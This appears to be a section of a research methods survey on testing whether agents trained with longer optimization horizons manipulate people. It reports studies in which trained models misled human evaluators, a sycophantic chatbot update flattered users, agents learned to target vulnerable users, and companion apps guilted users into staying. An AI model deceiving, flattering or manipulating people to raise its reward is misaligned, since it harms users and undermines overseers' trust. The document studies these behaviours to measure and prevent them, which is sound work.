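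### Testing on unfamiliar simulators

Researchers can look for exploitation by testing the agent with simulated users that were not part of its training, as Suh and colleagues did with their assistants. The table shows how much the judges' scores, out of 100, rose above the untrained assistant's.

| User in the test | Assistant trained on role-playing user | Assistant trained on fine-tuned user |
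|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 12.0 | 21.6 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations, unfamiliar to both | 11.9 | 21.7 |

The assistant trained on the role-playing user lost about 40% of its gain when tested with the fine-tuned simulators, while the other assistant kept nearly all of its gain with unfamiliar users. Scores from different simulators are only roughly comparable, but this test correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer.

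Testing with unfamiliar simulators also overestimated how much the training would help with people. The assistant trained on the role-playing user still gained 12 points with those simulators, but had no measurable advantage with people. The simulator scores appear to come from the same judge models as the training reward, which may explain the difference. An assistant that had learned to score well with those judges would keep its advantage whichever simulator played the user.

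A similar test for manipulation could work as follows:

1. Before training, set aside simulators built on language models from other companies, including at least one of a different type, such as a structured simulator. Give them the same user profiles and starting beliefs as the training simulator.
2. Run a hand-written influence script on each simulator. If a simulated user doesn't respond to a kind of influence at all, it can't show whether the agent's version of it works.
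3. Test the untrained, short-horizon and long-horizon agents on every simulator, using several training runs and several points in each run.
4. Count how often each agent attempts the influence, using a judge model that played no part in training. Separately, measure how far users' beliefs, ratings or decisions change.

The repeated tests in step 3 matter because results can change during training. In an exploratory study by Bao and colleagues, agents trained on either a smaller or a larger simulator did better with their own simulator after four passes through the training data, but this pattern had reversed after eight passes.

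Suppose that on the training simulator, 45% of investors put money into the restaurant after talking to the long-horizon chatbot and 25% after talking to the short-horizon one. If the figures on the unfamiliar simulators are 27% and 25%, and those simulators respond to the script, most of the horizon's effect is probably specific to the training simulator. If the figures are instead 40% and 24%, one model's quirks are unlikely to explain the effect.

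The conversations can help explain why an effect disappeared. If the chatbot still hides the closure rate but investors are no longer misled, it may also hide the rate from real people. If it no longer hides the rate, something in the training simulator's messages probably triggered the earlier behavior.

An effect that disappears on unfamiliar simulators could still occur with people if those simulators don't behave like people. In PRISM-X, for example, simulated users cared less than people did about a chatbot that acts like a friend. Influence through friendship might therefore fail on several role-playing simulators and still work on people. Changing the simulator can also reverse a ranking of persuaders, so researchers should report results for each simulator rather than only an average.

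An agent that succeeds with every simulator may still do worse with people, because simulators can share biases. *MIMESIS* reports that a customer-service agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4% to 84.4% of users played by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three models therefore overstated the agent's success by 19 to 21 percentage points. However, the human figure is identical to one Zhou and colleagues reported earlier, so it may come from their conversations with a different agent. In that case, part of the gap could exist because the agent tested on simulated users was better.

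Agents trained with the simulator from *MIMESIS* scored higher than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. They did better with each of the nine simulators used in the test, none of which either group had seen in training. The researchers didn't test these agents with people, and a bias shared by the nine simulators could have affected every comparison.

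### Wrong answers that people believed

There is also some evidence from real people that training on feedback can produce misleading answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually relies on a reward model trained to imitate people's judgements, so the agent learns from a kind of simulated evaluator rather than directly from people.

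For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues tried two such reward models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because human evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements.

The researchers then asked 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 programmers to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. People approved the models' work more often after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

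*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious flaws in this experiment. In the question-answering task, the reward model never received the text the question was about. The agent received only a short part of it, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

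Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two question-answering reward models, using the complete texts and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the agent couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result.

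Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. This is a reasonable point about the evaluators, who had little time to read, but a weaker defence of hiding the text from the agent, which then had no honest way to improve. The booking agents in the study by Williams and colleagues were in a similar position because their tool always failed.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers still holds for those models. That finding shows that an agent trained on an imitation of human judgement can mislead real people, at least when honesty can't earn a better reward. Each answer received a single score, so the optimization horizon was one answer. Misleading people therefore doesn't require a long horizon, but the experiment doesn't show whether a longer one would make it more common.

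### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from paid evaluators and feedback from a product's own users. The clearest public case of problems with user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

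The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the company gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model.

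The GPT‑4o case supports the prediction that immediate flattery can appear without a long horizon. OpenAI describes its training as rating a model's responses to a prompt, and says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case also shows that users can like a sycophantic model in a short trial, so a human test that measures only immediate approval can miss the sycophancy.

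However, this evidence is weaker than what an experiment would give, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI gave only an early assessment of the causes and didn't report how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, or whether users' beliefs or preferences changed.

In response, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would probably lengthen the effective horizon, which could discourage flattery but encourage dependence. OpenAI's two accounts don't compare short-term and long-term feedback in a way that would show which effect is larger.

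## Designing a validation study with human participants

A human study that measures only whether people like an agent can miss manipulation, as OpenAI's trial of the GPT‑4o update did. To test a simulated result about optimization horizons, researchers need to know the simulator's predictions in advance, then measure both the agents' behavior and any changes in people's beliefs. They can first fit the simulator to data from people, then publish its predictions, and finally let new participants talk to agents that have finished training.

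The order matters because a simulator has many settings, and researchers who adjust them after seeing the results can make almost any outcome look like a success.

### Fitting the simulator to people

Data for the first stage should come from the same task as the main study. In the restaurant example, a few hundred people could talk to the untrained chatbot, rate each reply and estimate the restaurant's chances after every turn. Ordinary conversations contain few attempts at influence, so the researchers would insert hand-written replies, such as a compliment or an honest warning, at random points. The next few ratings would show how often an attempt succeeds and how much people resent one that fails.

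These measurements also help researchers choose the horizons. Suppose 100 of 400 attempts succeed and failed attempts cause no resentment. The success rate is then 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 29%. With the ratings assumed earlier, influence breaks even at $1 + 2/p$ turns, which the interval puts between about 8 and 11. Horizons of 3 and 20 turns would fall well on either side of that range, while a comparison of 8 and 12 might show no difference even if the theory is right.

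A study that lasts several weeks also needs simulated users whose preferences change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in 160 people, who rated 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated those six again.

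Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings. A researcher who found the same rate among users of a long-horizon chatbot but had no comparison group could easily blame the chatbot for changes that would have happened anyway.

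The 17.5% probably includes some ordinary inconsistency in how people answer. Researchers can roughly check this with the dataset, because participants rated the six preferences again even if the planned event fell through. The 52 regular ratings can also help them estimate how much preferences drift over two to twelve weeks.

*HorizonBench* also gives a reason to store a simulated user's current preferences explicitly. Li and colleagues asked 25 language models which reply would suit a user after six months of conversation. When a life event had changed a preference, all 25 models picked the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers. In a further test, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, improved by 22 and 11 percentage points when one added sentence stated the change. The models judged replies rather than playing the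 user, but a role-playing simulator must infer its own current preferences from a transcript in much the same way.

### Publishing the predictions

Before recruiting for the main study, researchers publish the simulator's prediction for each agent and outcome, and their planned analysis. Suppose the simulator predicts that the long-horizon chatbot will shift beliefs towards investing by 3 points more than the short-horizon one, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,090 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the measured difference.

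| Measured difference | 95% confidence interval | Result for the prediction of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 4.9 to 9.1 | Right direction, but the simulator understates the effect |
| 3.0 | 0.9 to 5.1 | Supported |
| 1.5 | −0.6 to 3.6 | Undecided, since both 0 and 3 remain plausible |
| 0.0 | −2.1 to 2.1 | Contradicted |

Researchers also have to state in advance which direction counts as influence. In most human studies of manipulation, researchers instruct the agent to argue for a particular side. An agent trained on ratings has no such instruction and may push each person further towards what they already believe. If half the participants lean towards investing and half lean against it, the average shift could be zero even though the agent has made everyone more extreme. The simulator should therefore use each participant's starting belief to predict which way they will shift.

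### Fixed agents and low stakes

Researchers must stop training the agents before participants talk to them. A chatbot that kept training on participants' ratings could become more manipulative during the study, and people who joined in different weeks would be talking to different versions of it.

A simple version of the study compares a short-horizon agent with a long-horizon agent that has the same model and instructions. A more informative version adds the negative control described earlier by including two more agents, one for each horizon, trained on simulated users they could not influence. Researchers would then predict a larger difference between horizons for the agents trained on users they could influence. In this two-by-two design, the quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the difference between the two horizon differences.

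Researchers should read a sample of each agent's simulated conversations before any participant talks to it. Replacing a dangerous agent with a milder one from another training run would bias the study towards finding no effect. It is better to limit the topics or use a filter that blocks dangerous messages in every group and records what it blocked.

Akbulut and colleagues show how to keep the stakes low while still observing real decisions. In their finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds, one steady and one risky. They could then keep a $1 bonus or stake it on their chosen strategy, which they believed might double or halve it. Other participants decided whether to give up part of their payment to support a fictitious campaign group or to try a fictitious food supplement.

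The restaurant could be fictitious too, and participants could get a bonus of a few pounds to invest in it. The agents would also need to have trained on this small-stakes version, or a failure to transfer might only mean that the topic was new to them. Low stakes also limit what the study can show, because people may be more careful with their savings than with a bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues stopped some participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the campaign groups did not exist. This also stopped them from checking what they heard, which is one of the main ways people protect themselves. A validation study could instead offer a button that opens an independent summary of the restaurant's prospects. Researchers could then see whether the long-horizon agent discourages participants from using it.

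### Measuring tactics and effects separately

An agent can use manipulative tactics without changing anyone's mind, and it can change minds without using them. Akbulut and colleagues measured both the agent's use of these tactics and its effect on participants in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, they also instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

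In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not. Among people who initially disagreed with the model's goal, about 49% switched sides when the model was instructed to manipulate and 46% when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the comparison group, who read information cards, 31% switched sides. However, explicit instructions to manipulate strengthened more beliefs about investments and reversed more preferences about supplements.

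Participants were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to adopt it in conversations where the model cast doubt on other sources of information or disparaged another group. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

A comparison of horizons should therefore report tactics and effects separately.

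| | Long-horizon agent shifts beliefs more | Both agents shift beliefs equally |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon agent uses more manipulative tactics | Consistent with manipulation that works on people | The behaviour transfers, but has no extra effect on beliefs |
| Both use them equally often | Better arguments, or tactics the judge doesn't recognise | No sign that the horizon matters for people |

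A language model usually counts the tactics, but it can make mistakes. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used as a judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Agents trained for different horizons may use subtle tactics, which such a judge is most likely to misjudge. People who don't know which agent wrote a message should therefore check a random sample of messages from each group.

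Akbulut and colleagues also ran policy conversations with simulated participants, in which the model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when instructed to and 22.3% when not. These conversations were not closely matched to the ones with people, since the simulated participants had assigned levels of expertise and resistance. Still, the simulation ranked the two conditions correctly but got the amounts badly wrong, with both figures more than twice as high as with people.

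### People who never talk to the agent

Without a group that has no contact with AI, researchers can compare the agents with each other but can't tell how far either one moved people from where they would otherwise have been. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) shows why such a group matters. In the study, 488 people in the US asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of the participants, a tool called DISARM pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims during the conversation.

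On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. The difference of 12 points is good evidence that such disclosures reduce influence, because participants were randomly assigned to receive them or not.

The 15.3 points are harder to interpret. Each participant chose from topics on which they had just given some of their lowest ratings for belief and confidence. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, even if nothing happens in between. Some of the 15.3 points may have nothing to do with the chatbot, and researchers could estimate how many only by including a group that answered the same questions without a conversation.

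A validation study needs two control groups. One answers the surveys at the same times as everyone else and does nothing in between, to give a baseline without any influence. The other reads a balanced card about the restaurant, to show the effect of accurate information alone. The cards Akbulut and colleagues used are less suitable because they deliberately favoured one option.

These groups can be smaller than the others if the difference between each agent and no contact is larger than the difference between the two agents. With 1,090 people talking to each agent, a comparison group of about 240 is enough to detect a 5-point difference from either agent.

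### Several weeks of contact

A single session may be too short for an agent to build trust or for a user to tire of it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 people in the UK talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make the model more or less relationship-seeking, using five doses, and randomly assigned each person to one dose.

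In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, this advantage had fallen to 4 points. Participants grew more attached over the same period. Their sadness about the end of each week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points per week, and by more with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot.

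Kirk and colleagues varied relationship-seeking behaviour rather than the training horizon, but their results suggest that a longer horizon could favour or discourage this behaviour, depending on the feedback. If a developer rewards engagement, the advantage of relationship-seeking shrinks with each session. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear around session 32, and after about 62 sessions the relationship-avoiding versions would have the higher total engagement. If the developer instead rewards signs of attachment, such as wanting to come back, a longer horizon would probably increasingly favour relationship-seeking. These are straight-line projections well beyond the 20 sessions measured.

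The choice of feedback can also matter within minutes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that popular companion apps answered 37% of users' goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. An agent rewarded for engagement over the next few minutes would learn to send these messages, while one rewarded for whether people return next month might learn not to.

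The human study therefore has to collect the same feedback that the agents trained on, and should add measures of longer-term consequences. In the restaurant example, these could include:

- a rating of each reply
- the belief about the restaurant's chances, before and after each session
- the amount of the bonus the participant invests
- willingness to take financial risks on unrelated questions
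- whether the participant returns when there is no payment for doing so

Measuring whether participants would return voluntarily requires a separate period at the end of the study. Kirk and colleagues paid a fixed wage and bonuses for completed weeks, and 91% of those who began the daily conversations finished the study. That completion rate is excellent for data quality, but researchers can learn little from it about who would have left an unpaid service. They could leave the chatbot available for an extra week without payment and count how many participants come back.

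Follow-up surveys one week and one month after the last conversation show whether an effect lasts. Researchers can give half the participants the true closure rate before the final survey to distinguish changed beliefs from changed preferences.

The study should also randomly assign participants to have either one conversation or twenty. Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot in a single session and answered questions a month later. The odds that people chose to say goodbye to the chatbot were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so they don't treat this difference as causal.

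### How many people the study needs

To compare two groups of equal size, researchers can calculate the number of people in each group as

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the belief shift and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Smith and colleagues found a standard deviation of 25 points among people who talked to the chatbot without DISARM.

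| Difference to detect | People per group, two groups | Total, interaction in a two-by-two design |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 70 | 550 |
| 5 points | 390 | 3,100 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 8,700 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 78,000 |

Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed about 260 people because they expected a fairly large effect. The difference between agents with different horizons is likely to be smaller than the difference their tool made, since neither agent has a hidden objective and both may flatter users. A study with 260 people would probably miss a difference of 3 points.

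Testing the interaction takes four times as many people in total as the simple comparison, because all four groups contribute random variation. Researchers who can't recruit 8,700 participants could test only the two agents trained on users the agents could influence, and check the other two for manipulative tactics. If the rates of these tactics were as far apart as 30.3% and 8.8%, about 50 conversations per group would be enough to detect the difference, even if researchers scored only one reply from each conversation.

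Having each person discuss several topics also reduces the number of participants needed. If each participant discusses four unrelated decisions, and the correlation between any two of their belief shifts is 0.2, about 440 people per group can replace 1,090, because the average of the four shifts varies less than a single shift. However, someone who notices manipulation in one conversation may become suspicious in the next.

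Some participants will also drop out. If 87% return for the last survey, as in the single-session study by Kirk and colleagues, about 1,260 people per group have to start for 1,090 to finish. If more people leave one agent than the other, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, so researchers should try to survey everyone they assigned, including those who stopped talking to the agent.

The formula leaves out the agents themselves. Two training runs with the same horizon can produce agents that behave differently, and adding participants doesn't reduce this variation. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs in how far the agents shift beliefs, and each horizon has $k$ runs that share $n$ participants, the variance of the measured difference is

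$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{k}\right)$$

If $\tau$ is 2 points, researchers would need at least seven runs per horizon to detect a 3-point difference, even with unlimited participants. With 20 runs per horizon, they would need about 1,700 people for each horizon. A study that used one agent per horizon could only show that those two agents differ, because chance variation in training could explain the result as easily as the horizon could. Researchers can estimate $\tau$ in simulation before they recruit anyone.

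### Consent, stopping rules and debriefing

Participants can't give fully informed consent to an experiment that depends on their not knowing what the agent has learned. The researchers can tell them that the chatbot may try to influence them, that some details will stay hidden until the end, and that they can leave at any time without losing what they have earned. All groups should read the same warning so that it doesn't favour one agent. Even then, the warning may make people more resistant, and so make the measured effects smaller than among people who hadn't read it.

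Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation. Pressing it ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only to report technical problems. The team also gave participants educational resources every week and monitored their welfare throughout.

Their results also show that a study of this kind poses some risk to participants. They looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder about losing it, which they treat as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. If a long-horizon agent had the same effect, there would be about 47 additional cases among 1,090 people who used it. The pattern is far milder than a clinical diagnosis, and some of these cases may reflect random variation in people's answers.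 Even so, an ethics committee should see such an estimate before it approves the study.

The study should have stopping rules for individuals and for whole groups. A participant would leave the study if their score on a wellbeing questionnaire fell by a preset amount, and the researchers would offer them support. An agent would be withdrawn if it gave dangerous advice that got past the filter, or if more of its users than expected reported distress. People outside the research team should make these decisions, since the team may want the study to continue.

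The first group of participants should be small, although seeing no harm in a small group is weak evidence of safety. If none of the first 50 people is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6%. After 300 people without harm, the upper limit is about 1%.

Researchers can stop the study at any time because of harm, but to stop early for a promising result, they have to plan the early tests in advance and use a stricter threshold for each. If they instead test for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, and stop as soon as they find one, they have about a 14% chance of a false positive.

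Debriefing conflicts with follow-up, because once participants know what the agent was doing, researchers can no longer measure how long its influence would have lasted. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of the session, with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. An ethics committee might accept delaying the debriefing by a week if the belief concerns a fictitious restaurant. A month would be harder to justify, as would any delay for beliefs that participants might act on. One compromise is to measure the belief after a week, debrief everyone, and use the one-month survey to check whether the false belief has gone.

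The debriefing may also affect participants. Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's hidden objective first and explained the whole study only at the end. In between, participants reported less trust in AI assistants in general than before the conversation, whether or not they had used DISARM. The conversation may have caused part of this drop, and some of it may be healthy caution, but people who learn that one chatbot misled them might also stop trusting reliable ones. A debriefing should therefore explain how the study's agent differs from the products people use.

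### When the most vulnerable people can't take part

The agents trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target a group that made up only 2% of simulated users. If 2% of people are similarly vulnerable, a study has to enrol about 5,000 people to include 100 vulnerable ones. With 50 of them talking to each agent, the study could detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Averaging over all participants would require an even larger study, because a 30-point effect on 2% of them raises the overall average by only 0.6 points, and detecting that takes about 27,000 people per group.

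Researchers might try to find vulnerable people with a questionnaire. Suppose 100 of 5,000 people are vulnerable and the questionnaire classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would flag 90 people who are vulnerable and 490 who aren't, so more than five in six of those flagged wouldn't be vulnerable.

An ethics committee may use the same questionnaire to exclude vulnerable people. That would remove 90 of the 100 vulnerable people and leave 10 among the 4,420 people who remain. Such a study might find that a long-horizon agent is harmless on average but provide almost no evidence about the people researchers were most worried about. Researchers should state whom they excluded when they publish the result.

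Researchers can still safely test some parts of the simulated result, such as whether the agent can recognise its targets. They could train an agent on simulated users, 2% of whom reward it for recommending an invented brand of tea and can be identified only by how they write. In the human study, some participants would get a small bonus whenever the chatbot recommends that tea. The agent has stopped learning by then, so these participants don't have to be rare. A study could assign the bonus to 100 of 200 people, whereas at the 2% rate it would need 5,000 people to include that many. If the agent recognises them, it can probably pick out people by their preferences in real conversations too, although someone who wants a bonus may give different clues from someone who is lonely or addicted to gambling.

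Researchers could also study milder forms of susceptibility in healthy volunteers, who differ in how much they enjoy praise and how readily they trust advice. If the simulator correctly predicts that the long-horizon agent influences the more trusting volunteers more, its predictions for vulnerable people become somewhat more credible. But researchers can't assume that more of a trait or behaviour always has more of an effect. In the four-week trial, moderately relationship-seeking chatbots created more attachment than the most relationship-seeking ones.

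Clinicians could also read conversations with simulated vulnerable users and judge whether real patients would respond the same way. This exposes nobody to the agent and could identify a simulated gambler who gives in far too easily, but it can't show how often real people would follow the agent's advice.

Companies already have records of vulnerable people talking to chatbots trained on different kinds of feedback. If a company released two versions to randomly chosen users, independent researchers could compare what happened to the two groups without exposing anyone to a new risk. The researchers would need access to private conversations, and the versions would have to differ in little besides their training horizon, which was not true of the GPT‑4o update.
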